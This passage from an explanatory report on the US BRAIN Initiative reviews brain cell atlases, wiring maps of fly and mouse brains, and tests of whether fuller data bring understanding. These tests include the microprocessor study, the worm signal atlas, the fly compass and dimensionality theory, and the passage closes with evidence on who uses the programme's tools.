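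More recent work has begun to combine different kinds of data. A team from Basel and the Allen Institute used 547 tracing experiments to divide the mouse motor cortex into 16 areas according to where each part sends its signals. Liu (2026) reports in *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, a Chinese news article, that the team then checked the boundaries against the paths of single neurons and against cell types, and got the same 16 areas. The catalogue of cell types was therefore of modest but real use as an independent check on a claim about wiring. The results also suggest that the primary and secondary motor cortex work side by side when they send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord, whereas neuroscientists had thought that one ranked above the other.

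### Tools that reach chosen types

To switch off a cell type they have identified, researchers need to get a gene, such as the one used in optogenetics, into cells of that type only. Breeding mice that carry the gene works well but takes a long time, and breeding is rarely practical in monkeys and impossible in people.

The newer method uses enhancers, short stretches of DNA that turn up a nearby gene in some cells and not in others. Cells keep the DNA around their active enhancers loosely packed, and the census includes measurements of this packing. Researchers look for a stretch that is loosely packed in one cell type and tightly packed in the rest, join it to the gene they want to deliver, and load both into a harmless virus. The virus enters many kinds of cell, but the gene works mainly where the enhancer is active. Candidates often fail, so researchers have to test each one in living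 tissue to see which cells turn the gene on.

BRAIN's Armamentarium project pays for tools of this kind. In 2025 its teams published a group of papers on viruses that reach particular neurons in the cortex, the spinal cord and the striatum, a deep region involved in movement. The Allen Institute's *ABC Atlas*, the public website for the mouse data, now also links to a catalogue of genetic tools. These tools partly meet a need that reviewers listed as unmet in 2019. But a virus usually reaches a family of related cells rather than just one of the 5,322 clusters, so for now experimenters can test the broad divisions much more easily than the fine ones.

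### How researchers make a wiring map

Following a nerve fibre through brain tissue requires an electron microscope, because the details that must be visible are a few millionths of a millimetre across. The largest project so far is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of the project.

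A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 millionths of a millimetre thick. Losing several slices in a row would have broken every fibre that crossed the gap, so people watched the machine in shifts, day and night, for 12 days.

Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. Software then stitched the pictures together and corrected for cracks and folds.

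Artificial neural networks traced each cell from slice to slice and marked 524 million synapses. In a check against synapses that people had marked, 96% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 89% of the synapses present.

The software sometimes joins two cells or loses a fibre partway, so people go through the cells one at a time, cutting false joins and reattaching broken pieces. This correction is by far the slowest stage because the output fibres, or axons, are long and thin.

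By September 2024 the project had made more than a million corrections, some of them automatically. But only 1,433 of the about 84,000 neurons that the software had separated had corrected axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete. According to Bae and colleagues, an axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time worker can make 400 to 600 a week. At 500 a week, correcting all 84,000 axons would take one person about 340 to 3,400 years. The software did much better on the input branches, assigning 99% of their synapses to the right cell. A researcher can therefore identify most of the cells a neuron contacts if its axon has been corrected, but most neurons in the block don't yet have corrected axons.

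### The fly brain

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the first complete wiring map of an adult fly's brain. The map, made by a project called FlyWire, includes 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses from one female fruit fly. FlyWire was meant to let researchers follow a signal all the way from the sense organs to the neurons that carry commands to the body, which was impossible with earlier maps of the adult fly because they covered only parts of the brain.

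Correction took about 33 person-years, against 50 for an earlier map of about 20,000 intact neurons in part of a fly brain. That is roughly a tenth of the labour per neuron, though many of the additional neurons are in the visual system and are fairly short. The team could attach only 45% of the receiving ends of synapses to a neuron, so the map is missing some weak connections. The software also marks some synapses that don't exist, so the team usually counts two cells as connected only if it found at least five synapses between them. It is confident that it has nearly all the connections with more than nine synapses. The map leaves out electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, because the images are not sharp enough to show them.

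Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the wiring from the fly's ocelli, three tiny eyes on top of the head that detect light but form only a blurred image, to neurons that leave the brain for the body. They started from the ocelli's 273 light-sensing cells. Neurons along the path tend to receive excitation from the ocellus on the opposite side and inhibition from the one on their own side, in closely matched amounts. Such a circuit should respond when one side is brighter than the other, as happens when the fly tilts. The team therefore proposes that the circuit rolls the head and body to turn the ocelli back towards the light. Nobody could have traced this path in a partial map, but the proposed function remains a hypothesis and depends on software that predicted from images which cells excite and which inhibit.

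In flies, researchers define cell types mainly by shape and wiring, and they can check those types in a second animal. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, an early version of FlyWire's cell catalogue, listed 4,179 types and confirmed 3,166 of them in the earlier partial map of another fly's brain. The final version has more than 8,400 types. A type found in two brains is less likely to result from how someone happened to draw the boundaries between types. Strong connections were mostly the same in both flies, but the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, and the most common cell type in a region used for learning was nearly twice as numerous in one fly as in the other.

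BRAIN partly funded the FlyWire map of an adult fly's brain, according to Princeton Engineering. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* also lists Wellcome, Britain's Medical Research Council, Princeton University and the National Science Foundation as funders. A total cost is hard to find, but NIH RePORTER's *Dissemination of FlyWire, A Whole-Brain Connectomics Resource* lists a BRAIN grant worth about $1.05 million in 2024 for making the map easier to use. The images came from an earlier project at Janelia.

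In September 2026, Janelia, Google and partners presented a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*). Researchers can now compare male and female flies and trace the brain's signals past the neck, where the FlyWire map ends.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, said it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. MICrONS comes close to providing both. Before slicing the tissue, the team used calcium imaging to film about 76,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched video clips. Experts then matched more than 15,000 of the filmed cells by hand to cells in the electron microscope images.

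Researchers need both kinds of data to test how a neuron's connections relate to what it responds to. Smaller studies had suggested that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, tested this across thousands of pairs of neurons and found that it held between layers of the cortex and between visual areas. The result comes from one mouse, and it doesn't settle whether similar responses cause the connections or result from them.

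The project began because the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, wanted to know whether AI could improve by copying how the brain learns. BRAIN's director, John Ngai, writes in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* that the answer is now "closer to 'yes'". The article gives evidence that the map has taught researchers something about the visual cortex, but no example of an AI system that the map has improved.

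IARPA funded the MICrONS map first, and BRAIN later contributed money and technical advice. In 2016 Scientific American described MICrONS as a $100 million programme, but that sum covered several teams and not just this map. It is hard to find how much each agency contributed. BRAIN can fairly claim to have helped finish and improve the map, but IARPA took the initial risk. FlyWire also benefited, because it used correction software that the MICrONS teams had helped to develop.

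### What a catalogue can explain

The list of 5,322 clusters and the diagram of 139,255 neurons don't explain how a mouse finds food or how a fly walks. The researchers mostly accept this. Yao and colleagues call their atlas a "foundational resource". Callaway and colleagues hope for more, that genes will provide an explanatory framework for the other properties of neurons. The Betz cells offer some support, since ion channel genes may explain why they fire as they do. But explaining how individual cells behave would not by itself explain how circuits behave, which was the programme's goal.

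Supporters reply that later use justifies the cost of a reference work. If one team maps the fly brain, hundreds of others don't have to trace their own small piece of it. FlyWire offers unusually good evidence of demand. When the project opened the unfinished map to outside laboratories, only 15% of the neurons had been corrected, according to NIMH's *Researchers fully map neural connections of the fruit fly brain*. Many laboratories then did the tedious correction themselves, starting with the neurons they wanted to study, which suggests that they intended to use the data.

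The reply is sound but incomplete, because later users can work only with what the mapmakers recorded. To build models of the mouse brain, Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) needed to know how many cells of each type lie in each place, with types defined by genes, shape and electrical behaviour together. No existing atlas had this information, so *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* estimates it by combining several sources. A mapping project that starts from a particular question is more likely to record what that question requires, though it may serve other questions less well.

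### The whole mouse brain

BRAIN's next wiring map will be far larger. BRAIN CONNECTS, which NIH launched in 2023 with eleven grants, aims to map the wiring of an entire mouse brain, and of the human brain in less detail. NIH expects the programme to last ten years.

A mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the MICrONS block. Imaging a whole brain with the same five microscopes would take about 250 years and produce roughly a thousand petabytes of images. Correcting the tracing by hand at the MICrONS rate would be infeasible. The first grants therefore mostly fund faster methods. Teams at Harvard and the Allen Institute each set out to map 10 cubic millimetres, which is ten times the MICrONS volume and a fiftieth of the brain. Harvard's team chose the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory.

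In spring 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the Harvard-led grants, worth $3.3 million and $1.1 million in the previous year, as part of its wider dispute with the university. Ila Fiete of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the investigators, called it "a big blow for the field" in The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard promised temporary support, and the team looked into moving the grant elsewhere. FindATrial's *Center creating ultra-detailed mouse brain wiring maps*, a listing based on NIH records, shows the Harvard centre under a newer application number, so NIH may have restored or renewed the money.

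The rest of the programme has continued. The Allen Institute's centre received $5.6 million in 2024 for a project that runs until August 2028, according to NIH RePORTER's *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy*. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, listed a $4.7 million coordination centre as active in August 2026. NIH was still inviting proposals for faster mapping technology, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, according to its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

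## Tests of whether more data brings understanding

A wiring map of a whole mouse brain would be worth its cost only if such data help researchers explain how circuits work. Researchers have already tested this on a computer chip, a roundworm and parts of the fruit fly's brain, for which they had nearly all the data they could want. Theorists have also tried to calculate how many neurons an experimenter needs to record.

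### A computer chip with a known answer

Nobody knows how a brain works well enough to tell whether a method of analyzing it gives the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. It was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the bare chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The resulting map was accurate enough to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

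Jonas and Kording wanted to test the belief that neuroscience is "primarily data limited". They ran three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on the simulated chip, treated each game as a behaviour, and applied standard neuroscience methods.

The researchers hoped to recover a description of the chip that an electrical engineering student could give. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, saves the result and starts again. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

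Jonas and Kording started with the chip's wiring. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one region into several groups by their connections, including some that hold a value between ticks of the chip's clock and some that mostly reverse a signal. These groups reflect real differences in use, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the parts combine to add two numbers. The wiring diagram did make the simulation possible, which Jonas and Kording count strongly in its favour.

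Next they disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games started. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. The transistors that stopped only one game carry out general operations such as addition, and they matter to that game and not the others only because the programs have different requirements. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that some cells are specific to Donkey Kong.

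To study tuning, they compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightness levels, much as some neurons in visual cortex respond best to particular patterns. But none of the five transistors they show as examples is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game, when the screen also looked different.

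Finally, they looked for a few patterns that could account for the activity of all the transistors at once. They chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the patterns followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but finding them explains very little about how the chip processes information.

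Other methods gave similarly mixed results. Average activity in different regions had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly identified some links but missed others. Since the recordings were complete and free of noise, a lack of data can't explain these failures.

Jonas and Kording are wary of generalising from the chip to the brain. Evolution produced the brain, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Some methods may suit brains better, and Jonas and Kording allow that tuning curves make more sense where neighbouring cells have related functions. But in many ways the chip should have been easier to understand, because it is small, behaves the same way every time, and permits any experiment. Anyone who expects a method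 that failed on the chip to work on brains needs to explain which difference would make it work.

A better objection is that a competent experimenter would have varied the task. Jonas and Kording ran whole games, in which many operations happen together. They acknowledge that if the chip had repeated a single sum, removing transistors could have shown which ones do the adding. They also applied each method once, whereas scientists normally use one result to plan the next experiment. The study is therefore a poor guide to what good neuroscientists could learn about a chip. It is still good evidence against relying on data alone, because a better experimenter would improve on it by choosing a simpler task and looking for something specific, such as an adder, rather than by recording more.

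Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, had similarly argued that researchers had no meaningful account of how artificial neural networks worked, even though they could inspect every connection and knew everything that had gone into the training.

### The roundworm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map was less complete than its reputation suggests. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's underside, which earlier researchers had bridged by assuming that some neurons were typical of others. Even so, scientists have had a nearly full wiring diagram for this worm longer than for any other animal.

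In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how well the wiring predicts the way signals travel. They held each worm still, used optogenetics to switch on one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed the responses of the others with calcium imaging. From 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable response.

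For comparison, they used the wiring to simulate the same experiment. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, inferred from gene activity whether it excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. The simulation followed signals along every route through the network, since a neuron can affect another through several intermediaries.

The wiring was some help. Directly connected pairs were more likely to respond, and pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. But the overall agreement was poor. The team reports it as *R*², which compares a model's errors with those from simply guessing the average:

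*R*² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

The wiring model scored below 0, which means its predictions were worse than using the average response for every pair. A perfect model would score 1.

Synapse counts are a crude measure of connection strength, so Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

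Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemical messengers that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with the right receptors, and wiring maps don't show these signals. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing such messengers, and the wiring predicted neurons' responses somewhat better than in ordinary worms. In 53 pairs, one neuron reliably affected the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet several kinds of neuron responded strongly to it in ordinary worms. In the mutants, those responses were small or absent.

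Randi and colleagues note that the added genes cut their worms' average crawling speed to a fifth of normal or less. The comparison also depends on assumptions in the simulation that may be wrong. But some of the evidence does not depend on the simulation. Many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no response, and RID strongly affected cells that it barely connects to.

The Brain Activity Map's supporters could fairly claim part of this result, because a new instrument revealed something important that a wiring map alone had left out. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did. The result therefore supports the case for tools, especially those that control individual cells, but not the hope that a connectome would be enough. The signal map also doesn't explain behaviour, since the worms were lying still on a pad.

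Researchers have done better when they studied one behaviour at a time, using the wiring to work out how particular circuits turn a sensation into a movement. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, models only a core set of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The modellers simulated stimulating each neuron in turn and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Without any stimulus, the simulated neurons for forward crawling settled at higher activity than those for reversing, which suggests a built-in preference for moving forwards. The model also draws on recordings, so it does not test what the wiring alone can predict.

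### Models built from the fly's wiring

Wiring has been a better guide in the fruit fly, at least in circuits whose job researchers already knew.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of cell in the pathways that detect motion. The connectome gave them the connections and the number of synapses in each, but not how quickly each cell responds, its resting level, or how strongly one synapse acts. By assuming that all cells of a type behave alike, they reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers for a network of more than 45,000 model neurons. They then used deep learning, without any recordings of neurons, to adjust the numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips.

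The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, cells that respond most strongly to one direction of motion in a real fly also did so in the model. But the wiring and the task were not enough to determine a single mechanism. The team trained 50 versions from different starting values, and they did not all work the same way, so researchers still need recordings to choose between them. The team also had to choose what the network would compute, which they could do because other scientists had spent decades showing that these cells detect motion.

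*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) took a simpler approach to a much larger network. It modelled more than 125,000 neurons of the fly's central brain, using FlyWire's connections and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. All the neurons follow the same rules: each spike pushes the voltage of the receiving cells up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, and a cell fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu and colleagues tuned only the strength of a single synapse, setting it so that sugar-sensing neurons would drive a feeding muscle at a sensible rate.

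When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar in real flies, and many of those a fly needs to extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. The team checked predictions with optogenetics, and also applied the model to the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they tested were right.

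This is impressive for a model with almost nothing to adjust, but feeding and grooming are favourable cases because the path from sensation to movement is short and the team knew where to begin and what outcome to look for. The model's neurons are silent until excited, so it can't show how inhibition lowers activity that is already under way. It also omits the drifting chemical messengers that mattered in the worm. It would probably do worse on hunger, sleep or courtship, which depend more on these messengers.

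The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams tested different predictions. Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons they had measured. The fly teams mostly tried to predict whether particular cells would respond, and to what, in circuits they had chosen. That is easier, and a wiring diagram can be good enough for it without predicting the size of every response. Worms are also so small that chemicals can quickly drift across much of the nervous system, bypassing the wiring.

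Two further studies of the fly come closer to the original hope that structure would reveal function. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed from wiring alone that six little-studied cell types help the fly see shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. To interpret the wiring, Seung drew on concepts that scientists had developed for vision in mammals. The predictions were still untested when the paper appeared.

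The other study, *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, uses the connectome as a guide to which neurons researchers should stimulate. It suggests that the brain's neurons form small groups whose activity is largely independent. Other analyses of fly wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. Researchers could settle this disagreement by stimulating neurons and watching how far the effects travel, but not by collecting more wiring data.

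### The fly's compass

The best example of a connectome confirming an explanation is the ring attractor that tracks which way a fly is facing. Theorists had a model long before anyone had mapped the wiring.

In the 1990s, theorists tried to explain why certain neurons in rats fire only when the animal faces a particular direction. They imagined the neurons arranged in a ring, with each one standing for a direction. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and, through other cells, inhibits those further away, so only a single patch of activity survives. The patch's position represents the animal's estimate of its heading. When the animal turns, a second set of neurons moves the patch one step clockwise or anticlockwise around the ring.

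The model makes several predictions that experimenters can check:

- There should be only one patch at a time.
- The patch should persist in the dark, when the animal has no landmarks.
- If an experimenter creates a strong patch elsewhere on the ring, the first should disappear.
- The neurons that shift the patch should connect to the ring one step to the side.

These neurons sit in a ring in flies but not in rats, which makes the model hard to test in rats. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman at Janelia used calcium imaging to film the fly neurons while a fly walked on a ball. They saw the single patch of activity that the model predicts, and it persisted in the dark. Two years later, Jayaraman's group and collaborators used light to create a new patch, and the old one vanished. Electron microscope maps published from 2020 onwards showed the sideways connections and broad inhibition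 that the model requires.

Researchers have since learned things from the wiring that the ring model does not cover, such as how the fly uses what it sees to set its compass. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, traced the whole route from the fly's eye to the compass. They inferred from the connections which parts of the view, and which visual features, reach each neuron that feeds the compass. They then recorded from some of these neurons and confirmed some of their predictions.

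Even here, a diagram of one preserved brain can't show which direction that fly associated with a given landmark, because the connections that link landmarks to directions change with experience.

The compass also counts against the view that theory should simply have come first. The ring model had existed for about twenty years before anyone could test it so directly. Scientists needed calcium imaging, optogenetics and electron microscopy to do it, which supports the case for building tools first. But researchers did much of the decisive work at Janelia with private money, so it is weak evidence of what BRAIN achieved.

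### How many neurons are enough

In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (2017), Gao, Trautmann and colleagues proposed an answer two years before BRAIN's reviewers called the question largely open. Their answer applies to one common kind of experiment, in which an animal repeats a task many times and researchers average each neuron's activity over the repeats.

Suppose a monkey reaches for a target while researchers record from *M* neurons. At each moment, the activity is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and during the reach that point traces a path. The path can't twist in many directions, because activity changes gradually and the reach is soon over. Gao and colleagues express this limit as the neural task complexity, or NTC:

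NTC = (2/π)^(*K*/2) × (*L*₁/*λ*₁) × (*L*₂/*λ*₂) × … × (*L*ₖ/*λ*ₖ)

*K* is the number of variables in the task, such as time and the direction of the reach. *L* is the range of each, and *λ* is roughly how far one must move along that range before the activity looks different. A long task with rapidly changing activity has a high NTC.

They proved that the dimensionality of the averaged activity, roughly the number of independent patterns in it, cannot exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller. They then checked this against recordings from two monkeys that had reached in eight directions, with each reach lasting about 600 milliseconds.

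| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
| Time before activity looks different | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Change of direction before activity looks different | 1.82 radians (104°) | 1.91 radians (109°) |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The measured dimensionality was fairly close to the limit the task imposed, and far below the number of neurons. It hardly changed when the team discarded half or two-thirds of the neurons. If the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones, recording all of the about 500 million neurons in the monkey's motor cortex would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5. The researchers would need to give the monkey a harder task to see richer activity.

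Getting the number of patterns right doesn't guarantee that the path has the right shape. For that, Gao and colleagues treated a sample of neurons as a shadow of the full activity. A shadow preserves the shape of an object quite well if the object is simple and doesn't happen to line up with the light. Combining mathematical results on such shadows with simulations, they arrived at this rule:

*M* ≈ (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5*K*) / *ε*²

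Here *ε* is the largest error the researchers will accept in the distance between any two points on the path, as a fraction of that distance. The rule should hold for 95% of random samples of neurons. The figure of 3.5 comes from the simulations, not a proof.

Take their example of a monkey that reaches to points all around it on a sphere. Three things vary: time and two angles. From the earlier recordings, they estimated that *L*/*λ* is 4.41 for time and 3.37 for each angle, so:

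NTC = (2/π)^1.5 × 4.41 × 3.37 × 3.37 ≈ 25.4

For an error of 20%, *ε*² is 0.04, which gives:

*M* ≈ (1.4 + 10.5) / 0.04 ≈ 300 neurons

Because the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of the NTC, a task ten times as complex would require just 25 more neurons. Adding another variable would require at least 88 more, and halving the error would raise the total to about 1,200. Silicon probes can now record that many neurons. The neurons can come from different sessions because the theory concerns averages. For this kind of question, a recording of a million neurons would be far more than researchers need.

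Gao and colleagues set out strict conditions for the theory. It applies to one brain region at a time, and it assumes that the region's neurons are a fairly uniform mixture, with each task variable spread over many of them. If a task depends mainly on a few rare cells, a random sample will probably miss them. To test the theory, the team treated the 109 or 42 recorded neurons as if they were the whole circuit and checked how well smaller samples reproduced the full set. The results fitted the predicted logarithmic pattern well, but this doesn't show that 109 neurons represent 500 million.

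BRAIN does not appear among the funders that Gao and colleagues thank, although they had an NIH Pioneer Award.

### What dimensionality leaves out

Manley, Demas and colleagues later filmed up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Their paper, *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, reports that the dimensionality of the activity kept rising as they included more neurons. About half the variation in activity fell into 16 patterns related to the animal's behaviour. The rest was spread over a growing number of patterns with no obvious connection to what the mouse was doing or sensing.

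This result doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' proof, because Manley and colleagues did not average over repeats of a fixed task. Averaging removes whatever differs from one repeat to the next, including changes in attention or mood. The extra patterns may be part of how the cortex computes, in which case very large recordings are essential, or they may have little effect on what the animal does. Larger recordings won't show which is true unless someone also finds a way to alter the patterns.

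*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) provides more evidence that simple tasks produce simple activity. Artificial networks trained on a standard set of laboratory tasks had activity with only two or three dimensions, apparently because the tasks required the networks to track little more than one angle.

Low dimensionality may also be weak evidence of how a circuit works. Some neuroscientists had taken it as a sign that the brain's wiring has a special organisation. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, calculated the dimensionality of activity in a network of 800 neurons with random connections. For recordings about as long as a reach, it was as low as in Gao and colleagues' monkeys. The plausible values at that length spanned only about three dimensions, a range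 too narrow to tell one kind of wiring from another.

Zhao and colleagues recommend longer recordings and a different comparison, of how activity fluctuates in two situations. In their calculations, the result of this comparison depended more on the network's structure than dimensionality did. Without such a calculation, researchers might have kept making a measurement that could not answer their question.

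In *Dimensionality*, published in The Transmitter, Matthew Perich (2026) makes a more basic criticism. He argues that much of the debate comes from using the word "dimensionality" for different things. A sheet of paper folded into a crane is still a two-dimensional sheet, though the crane takes up three dimensions. Grid cells, which help a rat keep track of its location, are a real example. When researchers recorded more than a hundred of them, the activity mostly occupied about six dimensions, and within those six it lay on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut shape. The number of cells, six and two are all correct answers to how many dimensions the activity has.

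Theorists had predicted the doughnut from models of how grid cells connect, so finding it supported a particular account of the circuit, which the number six alone would not have done. Perich warns that arguments over whether activity is high- or low-dimensional can distract from what the neurons are doing, but does not dismiss research on dimensionality.

### When fuller data helped

The cases only roughly fit the idea that large datasets help when researchers already have a well-defined task, a theory to test and a way to intervene in the circuit.

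| Case | Defined task | Theory in advance | Intervention | What the fuller data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip | Whole games only | None used | Every transistor | Correct details, but not how the chip computes |
| Worm signal map | None | Wiring model, which predicted poorly | Nearly every neuron in the head | Signals that travel outside the wiring |
| Fly motion vision | Yes | Yes | In earlier studies | A model that matched 26 studies |
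| Fly feeding | Yes | Only that signals follow synapses | Yes | Mostly correct predictions of which cells matter |
| Fly compass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confirmation of the mechanism, and its visual inputs |
| Rat grid cells | Yes | Yes | None | The shape that theorists had predicted |
| Monkey reaching | Yes | A limit on dimensionality | None | Little about the circuit |

The compass fits best and is also the most complete explanation of the group. But the grid cell researchers confirmed a striking prediction by recording alone, and Shiu and colleagues predicted feeding well with hardly any theory. The clearest exception is the worm study, in which Randi and colleagues surveyed thousands of pairs of neurons with no behaviour in mind and learned something important about how the animal's nervous system works.

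A defined task is the most consistent feature of the successes, but the monkey studies also had one. Those studies lacked a theory that predicted something distinctive. Many different circuits produce low-dimensional activity, but few would produce activity shaped like a doughnut or a single patch of activity that moves around a ring. Being able to intervene was not enough either, since Jonas and Kording could switch off any transistor.

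Seven cases can't establish a rule, especially when most became well known because they succeeded. They also come mainly from small animals or from circuits with one fairly clear job. It is harder to say what would correspond to a ring model for planning or memory in a mouse, and researchers do not yet have such a model to test for much of the cortex.

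## Who uses the tools and data, and what has reached patients

BRAIN paid for tools and data so that other people could use them. Checking whether they do doesn't require agreement on what it means to understand a circuit. Laboratories have widely adopted at least some of the tools, but comparatively few researchers reuse the data. A few patients in small trials have had striking results from brain implants, and one kind of adaptive stimulation has reached ordinary clinics.

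### Laboratories, papers and start-ups

The best-known count of users is for the open-source miniscope from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). At least 200 laboratories had adopted it by 2017, according to UCLA Health's *$8.3 million grant from National Science Foundation will help UCLA spread technology*, and over 500 had by 2022, according to its *UCLA brain researchers receive $4 million NIH grant to supercharge miniature microscope*. Both figures come from the university that developed the device, in announcements of new grants, and an independent count is hard to find. Both also count a laboratory that tried one miniscope and gave up the same as one that uses ten every day.

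The two grants were largely meant to spread use of the device. The National Science Foundation provided $8.3 million over five years, and BRAIN paid UCLA $4 million over four years to design, manufacture and distribute two new models that can film deeper in the brain. The first working group had this kind of support in mind when it argued that good methods often stall between a first demonstration and general use.

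For other tools, even a rough count is missing. *BRAIN @ 10* (Ngai, 2024), the director's review of the first decade, mentions a collection of sensors and switches for nerve cells at Addgene, a non-profit that ships DNA to laboratories, but doesn't give the number of shipments. For software, Bader and colleagues counted stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are an unreliable measure of use, because giving one takes a single click and many people who rely on a program never do. The NIH evaluators point out that a tool can have many users without bringing its makers many citations or another grant, so the usual measures may undervalue the tools BRAIN set out to fund.

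Rezaei and Yao (2025), in *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science*, linked 7,448 publications to NIH's BRAIN grants and 6,138 to those of the National Science Foundation for 2014 to 2022. About 82% of the NIH projects had produced at least one publication. These totals measure output and are weak evidence of whether anyone used the work. Citations are better evidence of use, but journal reviewers were not fully convinced by NIH's analysis of them. Reviewers of an earlier version of that analysis, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative's Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, called the evidence of impact incomplete because it had no comparison group. The evaluators then added the 127 ordinary grants described earlier for comparison. A reviewer of Bader and colleagues also doubted that the adjusted citation score "really makes the case for the success of these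 projects".

Rezaei and Yao, who are economists at the University of New South Wales, went further and tried to measure what BRAIN caused. They compared American start-ups that worked on the brain with start-ups in other fields, before and after the 2013 announcement:

effect = (change for brain start-ups) − (change for other start-ups)

For example, if investments in brain start-ups grew by 60% and investments in the others by 30%, the method would attribute the difference to BRAIN. Rezaei and Yao estimate that, depending on the comparison group, venture capitalists invested 21% to 50% more in brain start-ups after 2013 than the trend elsewhere would predict, at valuations 23% to 41% higher. They calculate that each dollar of BRAIN funding brought in about $1.10 of venture capital.

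This is the most serious attempt by anyone outside the programme to attribute an outcome to BRAIN. The two groups of start-ups had not been diverging before 2013, and the result held when the economists left out companies that used AI or big data. Start-ups with closer links to BRAIN, such as those that employed researchers it had funded, also raised more. But the method cannot separate BRAIN's effect from that of anything else that made brain companies more attractive after 2013. A company counted as a brain start-up if it held one patent in a category whose title contained a word such as "nerve", "brain" or "Alzheimer", so a change in the outlook for dementia drugs could have affected the result. Investors also responded soon after the announcement, when BRAIN had built almost nothing, so part of the effect, if it is real, came from what they expected of the programme.

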